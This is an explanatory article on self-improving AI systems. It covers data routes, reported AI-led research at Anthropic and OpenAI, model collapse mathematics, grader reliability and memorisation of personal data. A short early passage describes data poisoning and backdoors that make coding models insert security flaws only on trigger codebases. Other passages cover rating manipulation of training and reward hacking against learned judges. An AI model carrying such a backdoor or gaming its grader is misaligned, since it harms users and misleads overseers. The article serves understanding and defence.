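# Training data and data security in self-improving AI systems

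## What a self-improving AI system is and which data enter it

A self-improving AI system is one that helps produce its own next version. It may write training examples for that version, score the attempts that version learns from, or write the code that runs the training. When the new version does the same work for its successor, the process is a self-improvement loop, and each model in the sequence is a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". For decades nobody could build any part of such a loop, but AI companies now run parts of it daily.

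Much of what passes from one generation of models to the next is data, so the self-improvement loop raises security problems as well as engineering ones. Anyone who can write to the data can influence the model trained on it, and possibly later models. Private information in the data may reappear in a model's answers.

### How a model learns from data

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts text from an enormous general collection, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behavior with much smaller datasets, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model receives tasks without worked answers and makes many attempts. A grader,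 which can be a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person, scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Synthetic data are training examples written by a model. The teacher model writes them and the student model learns from them, though one model can do both at different times. Outside data are information that the system did not produce: human text, measurements, user feedback, test results and proof checks. A test result counts as outside data even when the model wrote the program being tested, because the result comes from running the program. When a system trains mainly on model output, its models lose variety and accuracy over the generations, an effect researchers call model collapse.

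Training can also leave unwanted things in the weights. Memorisation occurs when a model retains particular training examples, such as a famous poem or somebody's phone number, closely enough to reproduce them. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns, and it sometimes takes very few documents. It can create a backdoor, an implanted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Quintin Pope, summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler from when GPT-4 was new, mentions experiments in which attackers got coding models to insert specific security flaws only when working on particular codebases. Ordinary tests would probably miss this behaviour because they do not contain the trigger.

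### Bounded refinement and open-ended self-improvement

Any claim that a system has improved depends on how improvement is judged. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, bases its main distinction on this. In bounded self-refinement, the system improves against a fixed external grader. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system changes both itself and the criteria or machinery by which it judges improvement.

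If a model practises programming against a fixed set of tests, its score can rise only when its programs get better or it finds a flaw in the tests, and progress levels off once its programs pass them all. If the model can also rewrite the tests, a rising score may mean better programs or easier tests, and an observer cannot tell which from the score alone.

AI companies use the term differently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. This definition depends on whether people take part, while the one used by Chen and colleagues depends on whether the standard for judging improvement stays fixed. A system that built its successor without human help, but was still evaluated by tests it could not change, would meet Anthropic's definition and still be bounded in the survey's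 sense. People who argue about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are sometimes disagreeing about which of these two definitions to use.

Chen and colleagues classify the literature by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement. The system may improve its behaviour in deployment (393 papers), its weights through a training phase (340), its evaluator (318) or the research process (139); the remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. For validation, a person may review every change, an automatic signal may drive the changes while people audit outcomes and control deployment, or the system may generate, validate and apply its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers study bounded refinement with people auditing an automatic signal, and very few study a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review.

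The survey also relates success to the quality of the grader. Self-training works where a machine can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and degrades where it cannot. Chen and colleagues cite an influential study by Huang and co-workers, which found that language models without external feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs, repeated revision improved fluency, style and terminology, but did much less for faithfulness to the original.

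The survey's counts need some caution because a single annotator made and corrected the classifications, with the help of keyword rules. The corpus consists of preprints, 74% of them from 2026, so most have had little time for peer review or replication. About 54 of the 379 papers in a supplementary search were off topic. The counts therefore reflect where researchers are active and are weak evidence of which methods will last. The survey also covers the leading companies only through what they choose to publish, so its finding that people still audit nearly every loop may not hold for the most advanced ones. Neither of the survey's axes records whether the objective was good to begin with, or follows one system as it improves first its outputs, then its evaluator, then its research methods.

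### The routes by which data enter

For someone running a self-improvement loop, the practical questions about each data source are who can write to it and whether it changes the model's weights.

| Route | Who can write to it | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Collected human text | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the collector copies | Yes, mainly in pretraining |
| Licensed or commissioned data | The supplier's staff and contributors; hired writers and annotators | Yes, in pretraining or fine-tuning |
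| Synthetic data | The teacher model and the people who instruct it; indirectly, everyone who influenced the teacher | Yes, once a student trains on them |
| Tasks with graders | The authors of the tasks and whoever controls the grader | Yes, through the scores in reinforcement learning |
| User conversations and ratings | Any user, including one with several accounts | Only if the developer trains on them |
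| An agent's stored memories and skills | The agent, and anyone whose text the agent reads and saves | Not directly, but later training may use them |

These routes overlap. Text collected as human writing already contains a good deal of model output, and Pope thought that GPT-4's training data probably included text written by GPT-3. Commissioned writers may also use chatbots. User ratings measure quality, but they also let the public influence the model's training. Pope describes how a user could lead a chatbot to express an opinion and then rate the answer highly, so that training on the exchange would favour that opinion later, but he reports no case of this.

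Stored memories and skills differ from the other routes because they can change a system's behavior without changing its weights. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Developers call the instructions, tool definitions, memory files and libraries of reusable skills around the model a harness, and the agent can often edit its own. Chen and colleagues order such changes by how long they last. A revised answer disappears when the task ends, while changes to memory and skills accumulate indefinitely. A system can therefore behave quite differently in June than it did in January, and an engineer who tests only the weights will see no difference. Some systems also use test-time training, which updates the weights during deployment, so a developer cannot assume that a released model has stopped learning.

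In a hypothetical example, a company pretrains Model 1 on web text, then gives it open-source programs that come with their own tests. Model 1 removes a function from a program, writes a description of the missing piece, and tries to write the function again. Each attempt that passes the program's original tests scores a point, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights based on the scores. The company releases Model 1 as a chatbot and collects ratings from its users. To build Model 2, it pretrains a new model on a fresh copy of the web and assembles 200,000 fine-tuning examples. Hired writers supply half of these, and Model 1 supplies the other half, made up of coding solutions that passed their tests and chat answers that users rated well. Model 2 will later supply examples for Model 3 in the same way.

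This loop is bounded on the coding side because the programs' human authors write the tests and Model 1 cannot edit them. It would become more open-ended if Model 1 also wrote tests. On the chat side, the graders are users whom the company does not know.

A sentence on a single web page can reach Model 2 in two ways. The company may copy the page again for Model 2's pretraining, or Model 1 may have learned the sentence and repeated it in a chat answer that went into the fine-tuning set. Deleting the page from the second web copy prevents only the first, whether the sentence contains a false claim or a home address.

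### How far real loops have closed

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their research is now done by AI systems. These figures are self-reported, and in several cases the company used its own models to produce them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company also gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run faster without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four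 to eight hours to reach 4 times. The 52-times figure depends on how slow the starting code was, so Anthropic cautions in a footnote against reading it as a real-world training speed-up.

In a more ambitious project, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The measure was the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

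Another test compared Mythos Preview's judgement about what to do next with that of researchers. At 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour, a Claude judge preferred the model's proposed next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the model's proposal only about 20% of the time. Anthropic summarises its own position as "We are not there yet".

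Anthropic followed this on 17 September with an index of automation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI devised, as running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic rated its work from internal records such as Slack messages and found that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any measured area. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

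The September post also indicates how much human auditing takes place at this scale. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent took it. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people.

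OpenAI's account resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

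In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of one of the two companies, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

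Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, and that METR expected no major obstacle from algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR had no confidence in that forecast, having changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He read METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

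Tests outside the laboratories support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists a trial from November 2026 in which the organisation gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee. This evidence suggests that AI systems do a large and growing part of the work in the loop, while people still choose the goals and decide what to release.

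### Whether data matter more than algorithms

An AI system that works on its successor can change the training data or the training algorithm, which here includes the architecture, the loss function (the formula that scores errors), the optimiser and similar components. Pope and his co-workers tentatively argue that data changes are riskier to automate, because current models get most of their behaviour from data. They regard most algorithmic advances so far as "value neutral". For example, the LSTM, an older type of network, is worse than today's transformers at picking up a pattern from its prompt, but there is little reason to expect it to be more hostile to users after training on the same text. They compare this with human values, which have changed far more through culture than through evolution of the brain.

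The argument is stronger when the process repeats in a loop. Suppose that a model with a slight bias against some group cleans the training text for its successor by removing whatever it finds "factually implausible". It may drop favourable statements about the group and keep hostile ones. The successor then learns from more biased text and cleans the next collection even more harshly.

An example from the same post counts against this claim. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can make a model's final answers more accurate while its written reasoning contains more mistakes. This change results from what the procedure rewarded, and it matters to anyone who supervises the model by reading its reasoning. The claim still holds if the grader's scores count as data, but Pope's definition classes loss functions as algorithms, and a choice about what to reward does not fit neatly into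 either category. The claim is most convincing for architecture and weakest for rewards. It also rests more on analogy and plausibility than on experiment, and its authors call for tests of whether new algorithms interfere with alignment techniques.

Another reason they gave priority to data was that models of the time could curate data about as well as people but were far from human level at AI research. That reason is weaker now, because models have since achieved a 52-fold speed-up by rewriting training code, which narrows the gap at least for tasks with a clear measure of success. A developer still has good reason to check the data first, but a model's proposal to change the reward or the loss function needs as much scrutiny as a new dataset.

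## Estimating how much outside data the system needs

A model can write synthetic data for little more than the cost of the computing, while outside data require writers, instruments or users. Developers of self-improving systems therefore want to know the minimum amount of outside data their systems need. There is no general formula. Chen and colleagues treat the question as open and note that nobody has established an "exchange rate" between synthetic and outside data. A developer can still estimate the amount for a particular system, and the natural starting point is the supply.

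### How much human text there is

Developers count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about 0.8 of an English word. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of public human text good enough for training is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times, so multiplying it by the number of passes would count the repetition twice. It leaves out private messages, images and video.

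Such estimates have changed a lot. Two years earlier, the same group predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It then learned that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. It also learned that models can reuse text without much harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

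Developers of leading models rarely publish how many tokens they train on, but one can work out a figure for an older model. Training uses a fixed amount of computing most efficiently at about 20 tokens per weight. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, with its 70 billion weights, at roughly ten times that ratio, or on about 14 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that training sets have recently grown 2.7 times a year. If that growth continued from Llama 3, training sets would reach about 100 trillion tokens in 2026 and 300 trillion in 2027. Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% chance that developers will exhaust the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

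The date when the stock of text runs out depends partly on commercial choices. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so developers often train well past the efficient ratio of text to model size, which uses up the stock sooner. At five times that ratio, the stock lasts until 2027. At 100 times, which could still be profitable under some assumptions about demand, it would have run out in 2025.

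Models could keep improving for a while after developers run out of new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could keep enlarging their models on a fixed set of 300 trillion tokens and gain the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in efficiently used computing before the gains level off. Epoch AI expects that human text may run out by 2030 but that training data as a whole will not, because developers can spend computing on generating data for reasoning, as a self-improvement loop does. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute at five times a year, while the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year. Unless developers find other outside sources, the share of training data that comes from outside the system will keep falling.

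### What repetition and better training buy

Early research on scaling assumed that fresh text would always be available. Muennighoff and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2023. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises their finding that up to four passes over the same data are nearly as good as new data, but the benefit of further passes falls quickly.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a developer could train a model with scarce data and unlimited computing. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many passes over the text made the models worse, because they began to fit chance patterns in it. Larger models did not help much, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

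A much stronger penalty on large weights, up to 30 times the usual value, fixed this. The error then fell steadily as the models grew, towards a predicted floor of 3.43 on the standard measure of prediction error. Training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions lowered the floor to 3.34, and tuning lowered it to 3.27. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the floor of the best combination. That recipe already included repetition, so this reduction in data is in addition to what repetition provides.

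Averaging eight models takes more compute than running one, so Kim and colleagues also trained a single student to imitate the eight, which kept 83% of the benefit. They were surprised to find that even a student the same size as a single teacher could have lower error than the teacher, so some synthetic data can help without any new outside data.

Developers should not yet rely on the roughly fivefold saving in data, because the experiment used around 70,000 times less text than Llama 3, and the claim that the saving persists at larger scales is an extrapolation. The result is still useful for deciding what to try first. A developer who is short of outside data should tune the number of passes over the data and the penalty on weights before collecting more text, since tuning them costs less.

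### Whether a loop can run on no data

Some researchers describe their training loops as using "zero data". Two well-known examples from 2025 are Absolute Zero and R-Zero. Chen and colleagues describe both as starting with no human-written tasks and a single base model that plays two roles. A Challenger sets problems, a Solver attempts them, and both improve during training.

In outline, each round begins with the Challenger writing a batch of problems. The Solver attempts each one several times, and a grader marks the attempts. Reinforcement learning then uses these marks to train the Solver, and trains the Challenger to write problems that the Solver gets right only some of the time. Those problems are useful because reinforcement learning compares attempts with one another. If the attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, they get the same score and the Solver learns nothing from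 them.

Absolute Zero sets problems about short computer programs, such as working out what a program returns for a given input, and runs the program to find the right answer. R-Zero sets mathematics problems and treats the Solver's most frequent answer as correct. If the right answer to a problem is 41 but the Solver gives 42 in ten of 16 attempts, training will make it more confident in 42. Chen and colleagues cite work on this mechanism by Tan and co-workers, who found that rewards tied to a model's confidence favour the mistakes it is most sure of.

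Both systems reportedly scored higher in mathematics and reasoning than their base models, but each still used a good deal of outside data. The base models had already learned from a huge collection of human text, including mathematics and code. In Absolute Zero, running the programs added more outside data. People also chose the types of problem and judged progress on benchmarks that other people had written. "Zero data" means that the developers added no human-written tasks after pretraining.

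R-Zero can improve even though its grader brings in nothing from outside. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) helps explain why. Processing data cannot add information about the world, but it can make existing information usable. For example, a large number determines its own factors, but someone still has to calculate them. Similarly, a base model may produce the right method for a problem in three attempts out of ten, and training can raise that to eight. This kind of gain has a limit, and it cannot teach the model about an event that happened after its text was collected.

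These loops are also fragile. Chen and colleagues found in a systematic study that self-play keeps working only when developers control both what enters the training set and what ties the reward to reality. When either control fails, the loop usually collapses. Challengers also tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn the reward, which leaves the Solver with too little variety. The zero-data results are good evidence that loops for code and mathematics need few human-written tasks, but they provide little evidence about how much human text the base model needs.

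### Why repeated self-training loses variety

A simple example shows how model collapse can happen even when the developer makes no mistakes. A normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1 represents human data. We draw 60 samples from it and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. We then discard the samples, draw 60 new ones from the fitted curve, and fit again. Each fitted curve is one generation.

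The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean always lies closer to the samples, in this sense, than the mean of the curve they came from, so the estimate is slightly too small on average. If V(t) is the expected variance after t rounds, then

V(t+1) = (59/60) × V(t)

A loss of 1.7% per round is easy to overlook, but after 40 rounds the expected variance is down to 51% of the original. A few runs that keep unusually high variance pull this average up, and in the median run only about 26% remains.

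The mean drifts as well. Each new mean equals the old one plus a random error with variance V(t)/60, and nothing pulls it back. If D(t) is the expected squared distance from the true mean, then

D(t+1) = D(t) + V(t)/60

V starts at 1 and D at 0, and they always add up to 1. After 40 rounds D is 0.49, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.7 standard deviations. The curve is then both narrower and in the wrong place.

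Now give each sample a 10% chance of coming from the true distribution. The samples then come from a mixture whose expected variance is

S(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 × V(t) + 0.09 × D(t)

The last term appears because the true samples and the model's samples have different centres, and this spreads the mixture out. The next generation follows from

V(t+1) = (59/60) × S(t)

D(t+1) = 0.81 × D(t) + S(t)/60

The factor 0.81 is 0.9 squared, because the true samples pull the mean a tenth of the way back in each round, on average. The expected variance is 0.983 after one round and 0.970 after two, but the decline then slows, and V settles at 0.918 and D at 0.082. Leaving out the drift of the mean would give a variance of 0.855, which is too low. The same equations give the long-run result for other shares.

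| Chance that a sample is from outside | Long-run expected variance | Typical error of the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 54% | 0.68 |
| 5% | 85% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 92% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.15 |

The first few outside samples provide most of the benefit, and their number matters more than their share of the data. Six outside samples hold the variance at 92% whether the total is 60 or 6,000, because a larger sample has less random error to correct. Adding more synthetic data while keeping the amount of outside data constant does no extra harm in this example, although the outside percentage falls.

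Language consists of distinct words and topics, so a bell curve models it imperfectly. Zenil works out the case of separate categories. Each time N samples replace the whole population, a standard measure of diversity (the chance that two random draws differ) is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N. With 60 samples this is again 59/60. Rare categories are the most likely to disappear. A kind of text that makes up one sixtieth of the data has a 36% chance of being absent from 60 samples, and if it is absent, it can't return without outside data. A model may therefore lose its knowledge of a minority dialect or an unusual disease while its answers to common questions look normal.

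### What each side of the collapse dispute assumes

The examples above omit much of what happens in real training, where developers keep old data, filter new data and reward good answers. Most of the dispute over model collapse comes from different assumptions about these steps.

Shumailov and co-workers published the best-known pessimistic result in *Nature* in 2024. They proved that, for simple models, collapse is inevitable when each model learns only from its predecessor's output and older data is thrown away (summarised in Wang, Niu and Li, 2026, *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*). In an earlier paper, the same group put a small part of the original human data back in each round, which slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

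The September 2026 revision of Zenil's paper withdraws his earlier, wider conclusion that any loop must degenerate if the outside share of its data shrinks towards zero. In his simplest case, each new model is a weighted mixture of the true distribution and the current model, so each round multiplies the gap between the model and the true distribution by one minus the outside share. Whether the gap disappears depends on whether the shares add up to an unlimited total. If the share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after t rounds is 1/(t+1) of its original size, so it shrinks to zero. If the share falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size.

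For finite samples, Zenil also requires the number of outside samples per round to keep growing. This fits the bell-curve example, in which a constant number held the error steady but did not remove it. He notes that a model trained only to imitate its predecessor does best by copying it exactly, so any improvement has to come from something else in the loop, such as a selection rule or new evidence.

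Two proposed ways to limit collapse are keeping the original data and checking synthetic data before training on them. Wang and colleagues report that Gerstgrasser and co-workers proved in 2024, for linear models, that collapse is avoidable if each generation still trains on the full original dataset. Experimental results are mixed. Martínez and co-workers kept the original data, repeatedly added synthetic data, and still saw performance decline. Briesch and co-workers also added new human data, and found that their language models' output stayed coherent but became less varied. Feng and co-workers showed in 2025 that checking synthetic data reduces collapse if the checking is good enough.

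In February 2026, Wang and colleagues proved the most general guarantee so far. In each round, the system they study adds new human data and new model output to its existing data, then trains on all of it without knowing which is which. Let a be the share of new data that is human, and let p describe how fast the model's error falls as it trains on more data, all of it human. After t rounds, the error is at most a constant times t to the power −min(p, a), apart from a logarithmic factor when p and a are equal. So the model approaches the true distribution for any human share above zero.

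The guaranteed convergence can be slow. When human data are the limiting factor, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds if their share is 50%, and 1,024 times as many if it is 10%. The model will also approach whatever its human data represent, so if those data always come from the same unrepresentative group of users, the loop converges on that group. The bias fades only if the developer corrects the collection over time.

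Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model of 125 million weights for 50 rounds, using about a million tokens per round. With no human text, variety fell almost to nothing and the model got steadily worse at predicting human writing. Variety persisted and prediction kept improving when 10% of the text was human. However, the proof does not cover next-token prediction, the usual training objective for language models. The theory also leaves out the filtering and reinforcement learning that developers use.

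| Work | Old data | New information in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and co-workers (2024) | Discarded | None | Collapse |
| Gerstgrasser and co-workers (2024) | Kept in full | None | Collapse avoidable in linear models |
| Feng and co-workers (2025) | Not the main concern | Checks on synthetic data | Less collapse if the checks are good enough |
| Zenil | Survive only through the current model | Human samples, possibly a shrinking share | Converges if the total and the number per round grow without limit |
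| Wang and colleagues | Kept in full | Human samples, a fixed share | Converges, slowly if the share is small |

The results in the table hardly conflict. The pessimistic ones hold for a loop that keeps replacing its data with its own unchecked output, which developers can avoid building. A modest supply of human data can be enough, as the optimistic results show, but under conditions that production training only partly meets. Keeping all human data from earlier generations is the cheapest precaution, and it is compatible with every result.

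### How the grader changes the amount needed

In the mathematics so far, outside data are samples, but they can also be judgments of the system's own output. Zenil points out that a chess program can generate all its own games and still improve, because the rules determine who won. A loop with a good grader can therefore train almost entirely on synthetic text and still receive outside data through the grader.

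Chen and colleagues rank graders by reliability and find that the loops with the strongest demonstrated improvement use graders near the top of the ranking. They call this a qualitative pattern in the literature, not a measured law.

| Grader, most reliable first | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker | Applies to few kinds of task |
| Execution feedback | Test suite, compiler | Wrong programs can pass |
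| Learned judge | Reward model, another language model | Limited by the judge's own ability |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement among its answers | Favours confident mistakes |

Absolute Zero belongs in the second row and R-Zero in the last. The order reverses if graders are ranked by the range of tasks they cover, since a model can report its confidence about anything, while a proof checker can only check formal proofs. The ranking also assumes that the grader works as intended, though graders can be faulty or attacked.

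The lower a grader ranks, the more human data a developer needs alongside it. A proof checker never accepts a false proof, however many generations use it. A learned judge contains a limited amount of human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gao and co-workers finding that when a model trains hard against such a judge, true quality rises at first and then falls, while the judge's score keeps rising. They also cite an agreement rate of about 80% between such judges and people. If a judge of that quality selected the 100,000 synthetic examples in the hypothetical training set for Model 2, people might dispute around 20,000 of its decisions. The developer would need fresh human ratings in every generation to find out which ones.

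Evidence on the bottom of the ranking comes from *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), in which three small models from 2024 revised their own answers over ten rounds. The study included 144 sequences of arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks. Without outside checks, the amount of text that changed from one version to the next fell by 55%. This figure compares rounds one and two with rounds six and seven, although Chen and colleagues present it as a fall over the ten rounds. The fall ranged from 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 84% for Claude 3 Haiku. Accuracy in arithmetic and coding stayed level or dropped slightly.

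In half the sequences, DeVilling added one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a fact, and the amount of change then rose by 28%. Chen and colleagues conclude that checking restored progress, but this claim is too strong because the study measured edits to the text, and more editing does not mean better answers. DeVilling also instructed the models not to add new information except at the check, which alone would make later versions more alike. The study involved no training. The flat accuracy is the more useful finding, and it agrees with earlier work on unaided self-correction.

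DeVilling also warns that some checks add nothing. Examples are a test that every program passes and a search that returns a paraphrase of the model's own answer. A developer can screen for this by recording how often each grader rejects an attempt. A grader that almost never rejects one contributes little outside data, whatever its place in the ranking.

### Measuring the need in each generation

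A developer can turn these results into a routine that begins before the first generation, by setting aside human data that no model will ever train on. One part should stay fixed so that generations remain comparable. Another should be newly collected, since a fixed set can leak into training and will not reflect changes in the world. The developer should also train a small version of the first model two or three times with different random seeds to see how much each measurement varies by chance. When Kim and colleagues did this with three seeds, their predicted error floors varied by at most 0.02.

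Each new generation then needs three measurements.

1. Variety: give the model a fixed set of prompts, sample many answers with the same settings each time, and count the distinct word sequences. Wang and colleagues used sequences of one to three words. It also helps to count how many different topics or solution methods appear, because a model can vary its wording and still repeat itself.
2. Accuracy on rare cases: collect questions about things that make up less than about 1% of the data, and report their score separately. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 80%, a fall of five percentage points is unlikely to be chance.
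3. Performance on the held-out human data: measure how well the model predicts the text or, for a grader, how often it agrees with people.

The developer should compare each result with the first generation as well as the previous one. In the bell-curve example, the variance shrinks by 1.7% each generation, which would be too little to distinguish from noise, but a comparison with the first generation shows that half of it has gone. A reasonable first threshold for action is a change more than twice as large as the difference between runs with different seeds.

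| Reading | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Variety falls, the rest is stable | The model is narrowing, or training has removed bad answers | Read a sample; if good answers have gone, restore old human data and widen the prompts |
| Rare-case accuracy falls, the average is stable | Uncommon material is disappearing | Add outside data for those cases in particular |
| Prediction of held-out human text worsens | The model is drifting away from human data | Return to the last good generation and retrain with more outside data |
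| Only the newly collected set worsens | The world has changed | Add recent outside data |
| The grader's scores rise, held-out results do not | The grader no longer tracks quality | Repair the grader first |
| Nothing changes over several generations | The loop is copying itself | Add new tasks or a stronger grader |

These measurements will not detect a trait that a student model has inherited from its teacher. Finding one requires separate tests. The measurements also will not reveal that the loop is efficiently optimizing for the wrong goal, a failure that Chen and colleagues say does not show up in the quantities a loop tracks.

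If the measurements show that the system needs more outside data, a small experiment can estimate how much. The developer trains several small copies of the next generation on the same synthetic data, with outside data making up 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% of the total, and repeats the measurements on each. The amount needed is the smallest one beyond which adding more doesn't improve the results by more than chance would. Repeating the experiment with twice as much synthetic data shows whether the system needs a fixed number of outside examples, as the bell curve does, or a fixed share. The estimate holds until the teacher or the grader changes, because either change can affect how useful the synthetic examples are.

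## Finding out what the system reveals about people in its data

The outside data that keep a self-improvement loop accurate come mostly from people, and some of the data contain names, addresses, medical details or private conversations. Testers can measure what a model retains of these records in two ways. In extraction, they try to make the model reproduce a record. In membership inference, they try to determine whether a record was in the training data, even if the model never repeats it.

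### How memorisation arises

Thousands of documents state that Paris is the capital of France, and during training they all push the model's weights in the same direction. No other text in the data helps predict a stranger's phone number, so the model can predict it better only by storing something about the digits. Each additional copy of the number reinforces what the model stored, while training on other text partly overwrites it.

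*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured how repetition affects memorisation by pretraining models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The team inserted biographies, chat dialogues, book passages and test questions into the data, and chose at random how often each would appear, from 0 to 256 times. The models memorised a text better when its copies made up a larger share of the data, so a password that appears once is at more risk in a small collection than in a large one. In further runs, the team inserted the texts at different stages of training and found that a model can forget sensitive text if the text stops appearing in training.

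The total amount a model can store is also limited. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorisation. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset and levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of models and found a limit of about 0.8 bits per weight, so the 3.6 figure does not hold for all models.

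A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, which would take up nine or ten weights at 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights would have room for 3.6 gigabytes, while the training text of one recent model of that size takes up about 7 terabytes. Such a model cannot memorise most of its data, but in principle it has room for hundreds of millions of phone numbers, so its limited capacity does not guarantee that any particular record is protected.

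Unusual text leaves a clearer trace in the weights, which makes membership easier to detect, but models are more likely to reproduce predictable text exactly. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a million web texts that contained no duplicate sequences. The passages that models of the same family repeatedly memorised were unusually predictable and easy to compress. This is likely because the model has to get every token right, which is easier when most tokens follow from the ones before. An auditor who looks only for exact reproduction may find a lot of standard wording and miss an unusual medical history.

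### Memorising a fact and inferring it

A model can also state a correct fact about someone without having memorised it. If a prompt contains a person's name and her employer's web domain, the model can often guess her email address from the usual pattern.

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such guesses explain apparent leaks. The researchers tested three models in 32 languages, giving each model the text that came just before an email address or phone number in its training data. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between prompt and email address was 0.90 when the model succeeded and 0.50 when it failed. Some prompts contained a fax number that differed from the phone number by only a digit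 or two. When the researchers counted only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

These results suggest that earlier studies overstated memorisation. They do not show that every success with a helpful prompt was a guess, because a model may have memorised an address that is also easy to guess. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones.

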